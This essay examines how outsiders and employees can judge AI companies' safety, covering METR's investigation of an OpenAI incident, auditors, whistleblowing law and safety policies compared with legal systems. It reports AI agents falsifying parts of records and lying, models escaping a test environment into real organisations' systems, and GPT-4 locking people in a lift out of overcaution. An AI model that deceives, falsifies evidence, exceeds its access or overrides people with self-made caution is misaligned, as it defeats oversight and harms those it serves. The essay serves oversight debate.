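METR acknowledges that the analysing agents made mistakes that it didn't notice for some time, and that in one case they overlooked a large amount of data. They tended to adopt the perspective of the agents they were studying, and one described a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. METR didn't catch the model lying, but it wasn't confident that it would have caught a lie.

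The attacking agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the records. The cases METR found were obvious experiments, and METR saw no sign of more ambitious falsification, though it couldn't rule it out. These problems would have affected OpenAI's employees too. Working for a company doesn't guarantee that you know what happened when its systems can produce more evidence than people can read and can alter some of it.

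METR's criticism improved the evidence. METR first worked with about 285 records, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After METR pointed out in a draft that the selection might be incomplete, OpenAI invited the investigators back and gave them a much broader set. METR was rightly grateful, but the episode also shows how much such an investigation depends on the company's willingness to help.

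### Tests by government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests advanced models, often before their release. Brundage and colleagues report that it and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have found safety problems that developers then fixed before releasing their models. These fixes are good evidence that outsiders can find faults a company's own staff have missed.

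Government institutes have sometimes received more access than other testers, including to internal documents and models' chains of thought. The British institute also joined Anthropic in a trial of a secure testing method that let each side protect its confidential material from the other. The trial used only small systems that weren't in commercial use, so it doesn't show that the method would work for a frontier model.

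A government institute doesn't need a developer's money, but it still needs the developer's permission when testing is voluntary. Brundage and colleagues also doubt that governments can recruit enough experts or keep up with the industry, and they would rather not give one institution all the power over AI oversight. They prefer private auditors under public supervision. These are reasons for having other auditors as well, not for discounting what an institute finds when it does test a model.

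Outsiders can also create risks when they test a model. OpenAI's disclosure of an accident prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 of its own evaluation records. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its models had reached the internet from a third party's testing environment and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

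### Payment, access and editing

Auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients have a strong financial reason not to offend them. Brundage and colleagues draw this lesson for AI from the accountants who failed to expose the frauds at Enron and Wirecard, despite having strong professional reasons to be honest. In other fields, a common rule of thumb is that no single client should provide more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees, but AI auditors may find this hard to achieve because there are so few frontier developers. Making the fee independent of the result doesn't solve the problem, because the auditor may still hope to be hired again. Brundage and colleagues recommend urgently looking for ways to pay auditors that don't make them depend on the companies they audit.

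METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at roughly $400,000. This is less worrying than a fee of the same size, because METR couldn't use it to pay staff. But METR says it couldn't have done the investigation in the time available without AI, so it depended on OpenAI for the tools to analyse the evidence as well as for the evidence itself.

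An auditor that refuses payment still depends on companies for access. METR admits that wanting to keep good relationships with companies affected how it designed its assessment of the four developers and some of the decisions it made during it. It seldom challenged redactions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Leaving out indefensible claims is good practice, but an auditor that wants future access may become too quick to judge unflattering claims indefensible.

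METR also let the companies withdraw without anyone being told. Readers know that four companies stayed to the end but can't tell from this whether a fifth took part and left. If companies with worse practices are more likely to withdraw, published assessments will make the industry look safer than it is.

METR's two projects had different publishing terms. In the assessment of four companies, each company could redact its own non-public information, but none had a right to approve the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor corrections and additions. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could remove any non-public information except a general description of METR's scope and terms. METR's private report included more than 100 extracts from agents' chains of thought, and OpenAI limited the public report to thirty.

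Brundage and colleagues think companies should see drafts, because auditors make mistakes and publishing them uncorrected would be unfair. They also want the auditor to record the company's objections and her replies. In response to OpenAI's comments, METR made corrections and changes to "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone." Those changes may all have been improvements, but readers who see only the final version can't tell whether any criticism was softened. Publishing the comments alongside the report would let them find out.

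METR has two replies to these worries. It stands by its conclusions and says that OpenAI removed nothing important to them beyond the redactions METR points out. It also fears that if it treats companies harshly, they will stop inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. The second reply is strong while such investigations remain voluntary. Platformer points out that OpenAI didn't have to publish this level of detail, so without the restrictions there might have been no investigation. This gives METR a reason to accept OpenAI's terms, but it doesn't show that the terms had no effect.

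The pressures on METR all favour leniency, so they give us little reason to doubt its criticisms. Its hosts would probably have preferred not to hear, for example, that agents at their companies plausibly could have started a rogue deployment. We should be more cautious about METR's favourable conclusions, and even more cautious about inferring that a company did well because METR didn't criticise it.

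Brundage and colleagues think an auditor should draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do in similar circumstances. An auditor who had to keep the refusal secret couldn't share this inference with the public.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's. Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. Rosenbacke and colleagues also quote Elon Musk, who wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said the direction was right although the details still needed work. These two statements express agreement but don't commit either man's company to providing that access.

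Amodei has since written that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. This starts to fulfil his promise, but a company can only show that access is "permanent" by maintaining it over time. It is also unclear what access like an employee's would include, since many of Anthropic's employees don't see its Risk Reports in full. An evaluator with an ordinary employee's access might therefore see less than METR did in a week.

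To tell a real arrangement from a statement of support, Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to name a responsible person, give the arrangement's start date, publish a number that others can check, and show that somebody has used or tested a power to stop. For embedded evaluators, a useful number would be how many of their information requests the company had refused. The same test could apply to OpenAI's pledge.

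Permanent access would remove some of the limits on METR's investigation. An evaluator who had been at OpenAI since the spring could have looked into the events of May and June as they happened and asked how staff usually dealt with such alerts. But she might have missed their significance, as OpenAI's employees did. She would also be working every day beside the people she assessed, and Brundage and colleagues warn that familiarity, like money, can bias auditors.

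Rosenbacke and colleagues complain that evaluators can look and warn but have no power to stop anything. They suggest that a company could give an outsider that power by contract, and that the law might later require this. Lacking the power limits what evaluators' criticism achieves, but it doesn't make the criticism less sound.

### Researchers without an invitation

Most people who test AI models have no special arrangement with the developer and use the same service as other customers. Trying to make a model misbehave may break the terms of use, and the developer could then close their accounts or take legal action.

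Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reports that none of seven leading developers had policies that comprehensively protected independent researchers. Some companies rewarded people for finding security flaws, but their terms generally prohibited research into safety. A researcher couldn't, for example, try to get past a model's safeguards to find out whether it posed a threat to national security. The brief dates from February 2025, so the companies' terms may have changed.

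People who look for flaws in ordinary software are better protected than people who test AI. Many companies have promised not to pursue researchers who act in good faith, there are accepted ways to report a flaw, and the US Department of Justice has legal safeguards for such work. In March 2024, more than 350 AI researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for similar protection for AI testing, usually called a safe harbour.

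A company may have good reasons for its restrictions. A researcher trying to extract instructions for a weapon looks much like a criminal doing the same, and criminals could falsely claim to be researchers. Brundage and colleagues would therefore protect only people who follow published rules, report what they find responsibly and don't misuse sensitive information. The protection would cover account closures as well as lawsuits, since a researcher who loses access to a model can't keep testing it. Developers could promise most of this in their own terms without waiting for a new law.

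Auditors with access face legal risks too. A company could sue an auditor over an honest report that lowered its share price, and most auditors have far less money than the companies they examine. They may therefore decline to examine the most dangerous systems, where their work would be most valuable. But if the law protected auditors completely, a careless one could approve a dangerous model at no risk to herself. And if the developer could then escape liability by citing her approval, people harmed by the model might have nobody to sue. Brundage and colleagues want any safe harbour for auditors to avoid this gap.

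## What employees and former employees can judge

The outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident spent six days at OpenAI's offices, while some employees have worked there for years. It is natural to expect employees to know more about whether the company is safe, and some people would say that only employees can know.

The American sociologist Robert Merton analysed this idea in *Insiders and Outsiders* (1972). Some scholars at the time argued that only black social scientists could understand the lives of black Americans, and Merton took this as typical of claims that people also made about sex, age, religion and nationality. In the strong form of the claim, members of a group have a monopoly on certain knowledge about it. In the weaker form, they have privileged access, so outsiders can learn the same things but will find it harder and make more mistakes. Merton counts members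 of a group as insiders whether or not they accept its rules.

He objected to the strong form because everyone belongs to many groups at once. If only black people can understand black people, the same reasoning suggests that only black women can understand black women, only young black women can understand young black women, and so on, until nobody can understand anybody else.

A researcher who trains models at an AI company may still be an outsider to its security team, lawyers and board. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, some employees say they have little more access than academics do. The OpenAI engineers who noticed unauthorised traffic in May 2026 didn't understand its significance until July.

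If only employees could judge an AI company, the companies couldn't judge their rivals either. Amodei defends building advanced AI partly by arguing that others would do it more carelessly. He hasn't worked for any of Anthropic's main rivals since he left OpenAI in 2020, so he would have no basis for that argument.

The weak form is much more plausible. Employees usually know more about their company than its critics do, and a critic who disagrees with them about a test result should wonder what she has missed. But if outsiders can get the same knowledge with more effort, we have to ask how much of it a particular critic has.

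Merton also considered the opposite claim, that outsiders see a group more clearly because they are detached from it. He thought neither claim was adequate alone, and that insiders and outsiders did best when they exchanged what they knew. For example, an employee who has seen three models released after a week of testing may no longer wonder whether a week is enough. An aviation engineer would probably ask at once, but she would need the employee to tell her what happened during the week.

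### Judging a field without practising it

The sociologists Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, distinguish people with contributory expertise, who can do the work of a field, from people with interactional expertise, who can't do it but can discuss it usefully with those who do. They began with their own profession, since a sociologist who studies physicists has to learn a lot of physics but rarely runs an experiment.

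Collins, a sociologist who had studied gravitational-wave physicists for many years, tested this on himself. In 2006 he and one of the physicists answered the same questions about the field, and nine other gravitational-wave physicists compared their answers. Seven couldn't tell which were Collins's, and two thought the physicist's answers were his.

But talking like a physicist may not be enough to judge physics. A reviewer for Physics World argued that a physicist from another field would be better at assessing a technical paper on gravitational waves than a sociologist who could pass such a test. The physicist would know from experience how to handle instruments and data. Collins and Evans call this kind of experience from another field "referred expertise", and use it to explain how managers of large scientific projects can lead specialists whose work they have never done.

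If the reviewer is right, a university researcher who has run her own experiments on AI models may judge a company's tests better than a journalist who has mastered the company's jargon, though neither has to work for the company to judge them.

*Virtual diversity* (Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo, 2024) argues that interactional expertise is enough for sound judgements, and that complex organisations depend on it because people who coordinate specialists have to understand work they can't do themselves. If such understanding were impossible, the paper points out, every criminologist would have to be a criminal. At Anthropic, the chief executive helps decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, and nobody expects him to have run all the tests behind it. So Anthropic can't reject an outsider's judgement just because she didn't run them either.

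Collins and colleagues think this kind of expertise takes long immersion in conversation with people in the field, so a critic who has read every safety report a company has published may still lack it. Many outside researchers have had plenty of such conversation. Transformer says it would be hard to find an AI safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area without close friends, colleagues or lovers in the same office or at a frontier developer. Several of METR's researchers used to work for developers. These ties help outsiders understand the companies, but they may also lead them to share the companies' mistakes.

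Outsiders can also know things that the recognised experts don't. After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster contaminated the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England, government scientists had to decide what to do about the sheep. The sociologist Brian Wynne found that the local farmers knew a great deal about how sheep and rainwater behaved on those hills, but the scientists were reluctant to listen. Collins and Evans think the farmers, though they had no qualifications, were in some respects more expert than the scientists. The scientists could have learned from the farmers without the farmers having to learn radiation science.

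An AI company could make the same mistake if its researchers tried to judge how much a model would help a poisoner without asking anyone who had worked with poisons. But the sheep farmers were a small group with unusual experience, and Collins and Evans wanted to distinguish what the farmers knew from the political rights that all citizens have. A farmer who has never heard of Anthropic has a right to object to the risk it imposes on her, but she can't tell whether its filters work.

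### What employees have

A job at a developer can bring several advantages, which don't all help with the same questions.

| What an employee may have | What it helps her to judge | How someone else might get it |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models, and models without their usual safeguards | What the models can do, and how much depends on the safeguards | An agreement to test them |
| Training data, test results, incident reports and code | Whether the company has described its tests and accidents accurately | An audit or a court order |
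| Knowledge of plans and budgets | Whether the company is preparing to keep a promise that falls due later | Usually only from somebody inside |
| Contact with the company's leaders, and some influence over them | How the company makes decisions, and whether its policies affect them | Work as an adviser or evaluator |

Employees who see a company's internal budgets can judge whether it keeps its promises about resources. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling AI much more intelligent than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by that date, spread over four years. Outsiders couldn't check whether the team received it, but Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had repeatedly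 turned down the team's requests.

Leike certainly knew whether his team was short of computing power. A shortage would not prove that OpenAI had broken its promise, because the company still had three years to provide the rest. But OpenAI dissolved the team that month, which made it hard to see how the company would keep the promise.

Companies decide which of these advantages to reserve for employees. They already give different staff different access, and they could extend some of it to outsiders, though this would complicate security. An outsider with access to unreleased models might also be freer than an employee to say what she thought of them, depending on any agreement she had to sign.

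### What employees can't or don't say

Employees usually promise to keep their company's secrets, and they may also need permission to publish. A former OpenAI employee described the company's review process to Transformer as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff. He said most comments from outside the research team concerned how the work would look rather than whether it was right. The review process also affected which projects people began, since few want to spend months on a paper they can't publish.

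A former researcher also told Transformer that OpenAI set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its disadvantages. The allegation is anonymous and concerns a single company, but if it is true, OpenAI's published research could be entirely accurate and still be more reassuring than its researchers' findings as a whole.

A company can discourage employees from speaking without dismissing them, by no longer approving their interviews. Suppose a researcher thinks nobody should be building these systems but wants to talk on podcasts about her work on making them safer. She has a reason to talk only about that work. Her listeners hear an expert describe progress cheerfully and may conclude that she isn't worried. So the lack of public criticism from most employees is poor evidence that they have no criticisms.

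#### OpenAI's exit terms

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, which for some was worth millions of dollars.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, left in April without signing. He said the equity he expected to lose was about 85% of his family's net worth.

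Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he hadn't known about the provision, and that he was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents that contained such provisions and carried his signature. The signature made his ignorance harder to excuse, though it doesn't prove that he had read them. OpenAI soon told former employees that it wouldn't cancel their equity, and released most of them from the promise not to criticise the company.

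In June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other methods had failed.

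The terms had an effect even though OpenAI never enforced them, because people who feared losing their equity had a reason to stay quiet. The terms also make it harder to interpret what former employees said, or didn't say, before May 2024. If someone left in 2023 and said nothing about OpenAI, we can't tell whether they had no complaints or had signed the terms.

#### Equity, loyalty and selection

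Current employees whose savings depend on the share price also have a motive to praise their company, so we should be more careful about their praise. A warning that could cost them money is better evidence that they mean what they say. Kokotajlo's willingness to lose so much is strong evidence that he was sincere, but much weaker evidence that he was right, because people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

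Many employees have friends at work, and some come to think of the company as part of who they are. Criticising it may then feel like criticising their friends or themselves. This can affect what they believe as well as what they say, and they may not notice.

The share of employees who approve of a company's approach to safety also depends on who joins and who leaves. Imagine that half of a company's employees think its approach is acceptable, and that each year 10% of these satisfied employees and 50% of the others leave. If the company hires nobody, the satisfied employees make up 64% of the staff after one year and 76% after two, although nobody has changed their mind. New recruits could make the effect stronger, since people who think a company is reckless are less likely to apply.

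Former employees are no more representative. Someone with no complaints who left for a better-paid job has little reason to write about the company, so we mostly hear from those who left unhappy. Their knowledge also goes out of date. A researcher who left in 2024 may know a lot about how the company's leaders make decisions, but she has never seen the models they are deciding about now.

### Coxon and Hubinger

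Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. In a series of posts, most of them reproduced in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He also said that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

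He thought the companies were at fault in different ways. In a passage quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic researcher quits over ‘out of control’ AI fears*, he wrote that many people at OpenAI hadn't taken the stakes to heart. People at Anthropic, in his view, understood the stakes well but were racing to get there first because they didn't trust anybody else to act responsibly.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work testing its methods for making models safe, replied that Coxon was right about what they believed. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for making superintelligent AI safe, and wasn't clearly on track to have one. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote in a personal capacity that Coxon's posts were well worth reading and that AI developers believed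 their technology could cause human extinction, as LBC's *They're gambling with our lives* (2026) reports.

#### What their access tells us

Coxon was well placed to report what his colleagues thought. He said that executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press and are more frightened in private, where an outsider couldn't have heard them. His account contradicts some sceptics, who suspect that AI companies exaggerate the danger to make their products sound impressive. People at a company where worrying is respectable might exaggerate their fears to one another, but they would hardly do so to attract customers.

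Hubinger's reply supports this part of Coxon's account, but not all of it. "Could kill us all" is true whether the chance is 1% or 90%. Hubinger's estimate was for the next ten years, so we can infer little from it about how likely he thought extinction was by the end of the decade. Both men know their own colleagues best, and those colleagues may not be typical of everyone building AI.

Their access is less helpful for predicting extinction. They have seen how quickly models improve, which is relevant to how soon a dangerous one might arrive. But Coxon and Hubinger agree that current models couldn't wipe us out, and neither has observed a superintelligent system. Their forecasts rest partly on arguments about what such a system would do, and people outside Anthropic can examine those arguments too. It would be a mistake to treat Hubinger's personal estimate as a measurement, since people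 who worry about AI are more likely to become safety researchers.

His statement that Anthropic has no plan deserves more weight. If the company had a convincing plan for making superintelligent AI safe, someone in his position would very probably know about it. He also had no obvious reason to make up something so embarrassing about his employer.

#### When people with similar access disagree

Coxon and Hubinger seem to agree that the danger is serious and that Anthropic doesn't yet know how to deal with it. But Coxon thinks the company is acting irresponsibly, whereas Hubinger stayed. These positions are partly compatible, since people can try their best at something they shouldn't be doing.

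Whether Anthropic should stay in the race depends partly on what its rivals would do if it dropped out, and much of the evidence about this comes from outside Anthropic. It also depends on whether expecting others to be more reckless justifies taking the risk, which is a moral question that neither pretraining researchers nor safety researchers have secret information about.

A defender of Anthropic could point out that the two men had different access, and that Hubinger may know about safety research Coxon never saw. That would be a good reason to ask Hubinger about the research, but Coxon may likewise have known more about how fast the models were improving. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe both men as people doing the work rather than outside critics, so we can't settle their disagreement by asking who was an insider.

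Many more people have stayed at Anthropic than have resigned in protest, but that doesn't settle whether the company is reckless. We would expect the same if it were, because the staff have salaries, shares and friends there, and those who disapproved most may never have joined. Agreement among fifty employees who had read the same internal report and discussed it with each other would also be much weaker evidence than agreement among fifty people who had studied the question separately.

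It is more useful to ask what each person saw and how it supports his conclusion. Coxon's warning would be stronger if he could describe a particular decision in which Anthropic chose speed over safety, which his former colleagues could then confirm or deny. Confidentiality may prevent this. If so, we should treat his general judgement as a reason to investigate, but not assume that the missing details would prove him right. He helped to train the models he condemns, which may affect his standing to blame the company but doesn't make his account of what he saw less reliable.

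### Reporting a concern

Employees who are worried about safety can, without resigning, tell a manager, use a company's confidential reporting procedure, or go to a public authority. Most people seem to raise concerns inside their company first. About three-quarters of those who have received awards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission for reporting financial misconduct had done so. Their information led to successful cases, so they may not be typical of everyone with a concern.

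In July 2025 a coalition of whistleblowing organisations, AI safety groups and academics asked AI companies to publish their internal whistleblowing policies. Of six leading companies, only OpenAI had done so, after the dispute over its exit terms, so people deciding where to work couldn't compare the companies' policies. No major AI company published figures on how many reports it received or what came of them.

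Some employees know little about their company's policy for reporting problems. In interviews with the campaign's organisers, one employee said that even asking about the procedure felt uncomfortable. Another expected that someone who used it would suffer subtle consequences rather than lose his job. The organisers' impression of one company's system, based on conversations with individuals, was "okay". Interviews like these can show that some employees are afraid to report a problem, but not how many.

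It can be hard to tell from outside whether a company has punished someone for speaking up. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher at OpenAI, sent its board a memo in 2023 criticising the company's security. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024, saying he had leaked information. He said the document he had shared was harmless and that the company had told him the memo was a major reason for his dismissal. OpenAI denied that it had dismissed him for his warnings. Outsiders would need to see the document and find out how OpenAI had treated other people who shared similar ones to know whom to believe.

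#### California and the European Union

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a danger, or from making contracts that prevent them from reporting it. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with the power to investigate. They don't need proof, but they must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the Act.

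The largest developers must also provide an anonymous way to report such concerns internally. They must give the person who raised a concern monthly updates on any investigation, and tell their directors and senior officers about the reports every quarter.

However, these protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher would probably qualify, but someone like Coxon, who worked on pretraining, might not. The protections also don't cover contractors, or employees who take their concerns to a newspaper. Other Californian laws protect employees more widely when they report that their employer has broken the law, but those laws don't help someone worried about a danger that no law prohibits.

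The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects more people, including contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former employees. It covers reports of breaches of EU law, which since August 2026 have included breaches of the AI Act. People can report to their employer or go straight to a public authority. They can also go to the press if the authority hasn't taken appropriate action in time, usually within three months, or if they have reasonable grounds to believe the public is in imminent danger.

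A researcher in San Francisco may get little help from the directive, because it works through the national laws of EU countries. If her American employer dismissed her, she would probably have to sue in an American court. She could still send information to the European Commission's AI Office, which opened an online service for anonymous reports in November 2025.

Little public information exists about how often AI employees have used any of these laws. From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish an annual anonymised summary of reports made under the state's Act. A small number of reports would be hard to interpret. Employees could have seen few dangers or been afraid to report them, or the Act might not protect most of those who had seen dangers.

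## How far a company's safety policy resembles a legal system

When an employee reports a breach of her company's safety policy, somebody has to decide whether the policy was breached. In a dispute about a law, a court decides, and its reading of the law then has an authority that no other reading has. If a safety policy is like a legal system, a developer could claim the same authority for its own reading, and outsiders who read the policy differently would be like litigants who won't accept the verdict.

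Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy resembles a statute in having numbered versions, effective dates, appendices, and a staff member who interprets it. A golf club's rules can have all of these too, so comparing the policy to a legal system also requires knowing what gives a legal official's interpretation its authority.

### Recognition, change and adjudication

In *The Concept of Law*, Hart imagined a community that had only primary rules, which tell people how to behave, such as a rule against stealing. If its members disagreed about what the rules were, they would have no agreed way to find out. They couldn't change a rule deliberately and would have to wait for customs to shift. Quarrels about whether someone had broken a rule could go on for ever, because nobody would have the authority to end them.

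Hart thought that a community with only primary rules acquires a legal system by adding secondary rules, which are rules about the primary ones. A rule of recognition identifies which rules count. Rules of change give certain people the power to make and repeal rules. Rules of adjudication give certain people the power to decide authoritatively whether someone has broken a rule.

Anthropic makes it easy to identify which version of its safety policy is in force. Hart wrote that the simplest rule of recognition might refer people to a list carved on a public monument, and Anthropic has a web page that serves the same purpose. It lists the current and earlier versions of the policy, with marked-up copies showing the changes. Version 3.3 took effect on 26 May 2026, and Anthropic replaced it with version 3.4 on 8 July, so a critic who quotes version 3.3 against a decision made in August may be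 quoting the wrong text.

For Hart, a list of rules has authority only because officials treat it as authoritative. Suppose a company's staff ignored its published policy and worked from a looser internal memo. Hart might say the memo contained the company's real rules. Outsiders could still hold the company to the published text, but their complaint would be that the company had misled them about its rules.

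Anthropic also has a rule of change. The board approves amendments, and the company consults its Long-Term Benefit Trust about them. Hart worried that a community without such a rule would be stuck with old rules. Anthropic has nearly the opposite problem, because its board can repeal any rule in the policy that restrains the company, unlike a factory owner, who can lobby against a pollution law but can't repeal it.

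Hart thought that people use a similar power, on a small scale, when they make contracts and wills. A safety policy is more like a will than a contract, because its author can rewrite it alone, as often as they like. If a woman changes her will, a nephew who was hoping for the house usually has no claim. He has a better complaint if she promised him the house and he gave up his own flat because of it. That complaint rests on her promise, so it doesn't help her to point out that she followed the correct procedure for changing a will.

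A company's safety policy resembles a legal system least in adjudication. Anthropic's designated officer interprets the policy, and the officer and the chief executive decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. According to Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, staff can report possible breaches through an anonymous channel, separate from its emergency system and its forum for suggesting improvements. Outside experts review some Risk Reports. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* quotes the company's requirement that they be "free of major conflicts of interest". Anthropic wants these experts' verdicts to carry weight, which is not a promise to follow them.

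Anthropic has something like a rule of adjudication for its staff. If two engineers disagree about which protections a model needs, the officer can settle the matter, and accepting the decision is part of the engineers' job. The policy contains no comparable way to settle a dispute between Anthropic and an outsider.

### Fuller's eight requirements

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller asked instead how an attempt to make law can fail. In *The Morality of Law* (1964) he told the story of King Rex, who sets out to reform his country's legal system and fails in eight ways. Fuller derived eight requirements from these failures. He thought that legal systems meet them to different degrees, but that a system that completely failed any one of them wouldn't be a legal system.

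| Requirement | A ruler fails it if he | A developer would fail it if it |
|---|---|---|
| Generality | Decides every case as it comes, without rules | Chose safeguards for each model afresh |
| Publicity | Keeps his rules secret | Kept its danger thresholds secret |
| Prospectivity | Punishes people under rules he made afterwards | Moved a threshold after crossing it and backdated the change |
| Clarity | Writes rules that nobody can understand | Relied on terms that could mean almost anything |
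| Consistency | Requires and forbids the same act | Promised both to publish a test and to keep it secret |
| Possibility | Demands what nobody can do | Promised protections that nobody could build |
| Constancy | Changes the rules too often for people to follow them | Amended its policy before readers had absorbed the last version |
| Congruence | Ignores his own rules when he decides cases | Released models without regard to its policy |

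Anthropic does well on publicity but less well on constancy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) took effect on 2 April, 37 days after version 3.0, and the company issued three more versions by 8 July. Some of the amendments arguably improved the policy, such as the one that let the Trust ask for outside reviews. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report, which covers two revised thresholds and the rules on redaction. This helps readers keep up, but a recruit or rival who had relied on the February text would still have had to check the policy again four times by mid-July.

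Anthropic's old policy met Fuller's requirement that a rule be possible to follow. It required the company to have adequate protections or stop, and stopping was possible, though it might have been very expensive. One of Anthropic's reasons for dropping its pledge to pause was that a single company might be unable to achieve some of the higher protections. Fuller would agree that a rule demanding the impossible is bad, but the old policy didn't require Anthropic to build those protections whatever happened.

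Congruence is hard to check when a policy lacks clarity. thezvi describes the design principle of version 3.0 as flexibility and a "strong argument". If the company judges the strength of its own arguments, outsiders will find it hard to show that it has departed from the policy, and its staff may find it hard to tell too. Vague rules aren't always a mistake, however, since nobody can foresee every danger from a new technology. Legislatures use words like "reasonable" for the same reason, but courts can then decide what is reasonable.

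Even a company whose policy fully met Fuller's requirements would gain less than a ruler whose laws did. Fuller thought of the requirements as part of a bargain in which the ruler tells people which rules to follow and undertakes to judge them only by those rules, which protects them from their ruler. Anthropic writes its policy for itself, so it doesn't need protection from its own amendments, and the people its models endanger aren't being asked to obey the policy. The company therefore can't earn the kind of obedience from them that a king might earn through clear and stable laws.

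Fuller would probably still have called the policy a kind of law. He defined law as the enterprise of subjecting human conduct to the governance of rules, and accepted that clubs, churches and universities had their own small legal systems. But a club can set a dress code that binds only its members. In a review of Fuller's book, Hart wrote that rulers could meet all eight requirements and still pursue wicked ends. Similarly, a company could state clearly, publicly and consistently that it would accept a one in ten chance of catastrophe.

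### Judging one's own case

Rosenbacke and colleagues say that a company testing its own product is "judge and party at once". They cite Dr Bonham's Case, decided in 1610, for the old principle that nobody should judge his own case. The College of Physicians in London had fined Thomas Bonham for practising medicine without its licence, and later imprisoned him. The college had a right to half of such fines, and the judge Edward Coke held that its officers couldn't be judges and parties in the same case.

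Anthropic wrote its own goal of finding flaws in its safeguards, decided what would count as meeting it, built the system, and announced in October that it had succeeded. That conclusion may well be right. When Anthropic set the goal in February, it gave itself until January 2027 and claimed only "moderate confidence" of success, so it doesn't seem to have chosen something it had already done. But if an outsider thinks the bug bounty's findings were more substantial than the system's, Anthropic's announcement doesn't settle the matter.

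In a more unusual example, Anthropic included Claude's review of the risk assessment in the August Risk Report's section on the danger that models might act against their developers' intentions. Claude may notice mistakes that people have missed. But Anthropic trained Claude, and the assessment concerns models like it, so its review can't replace an independent one.

Anthropic can reply that everyone has to judge their own conduct. A driver should watch her own speed, and doing so does not make her a judge in her own case. The principle that nobody should be a judge in their own case applies when someone else accuses her of speeding and she claims the right to acquit herself. In the same way, Anthropic ought to check whether it is following its policy, and it goes wrong only if it treats its own finding as settling a dispute with its critics.

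Courts allow a judge with an interest in a case to decide it when every available judge has one, because somebody has to. A developer could have used this argument to justify judging its own safety when nobody outside the industry understood its models. The argument is weaker now that METR and government institutes test those models. Even where it justifies letting an interested judge decide, she is no less likely to favour herself.

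### Rules for Claude and rules for Anthropic

When people compare AI companies with legal systems, they may mean that law is a good model for how an AI system should behave or for how a company should control its own conduct, and these two claims are easy to confuse.

Anthropic invites comparison with a legal system by calling one of its documents a "constitution". In the current version, which is 79 pages long and was published in January 2026, Anthropic explains to its AI model, Claude, what values it wants the model to have and why. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) calls the constitution the most sophisticated document on AI governance that any company has published.

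*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) compares a legal system to an earlier version of Anthropic's training method, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. Writing the principles resembles legislating, deciding what they mean for a particular answer resembles judging, and adjusting the model to fit those decisions resembles enforcement.

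He and colleagues show how much can go wrong when a model interprets rules. They gave GPT-4 the role of a lift operator bound by Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm people or let them come to harm. They then told it that the city was under lockdown because of a deadly virus and that a couple wanted to go down to the lobby. GPT-4 responded by locking the couple in the lift for their own safety. A judge who read a statute this way could expect a higher court to overrule her, but He and colleagues found no equivalent of an appeal in the training method.

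In tests on 5,000 real scenarios, two remedies borrowed from law each made a panel of interpreters more likely to agree on whether an answer complied with a rule. One was to rewrite ambiguous rules, as government agencies do, and the other was to give instructions on how to interpret them, as courts do.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares AI models with judges. A judge looks for patterns in earlier decisions and extends them to a new case, and a model does something similar with its training data. The patterns may support several answers, so both need principles for choosing between them. Caputo therefore thinks legal theorists and AI researchers could learn from each other.

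If Claude one day applied its constitution as consistently as the best court applies a statute, we would know that Anthropic could write good rules for Claude and get Claude to follow them, but not whether anybody could make Anthropic itself follow a rule.

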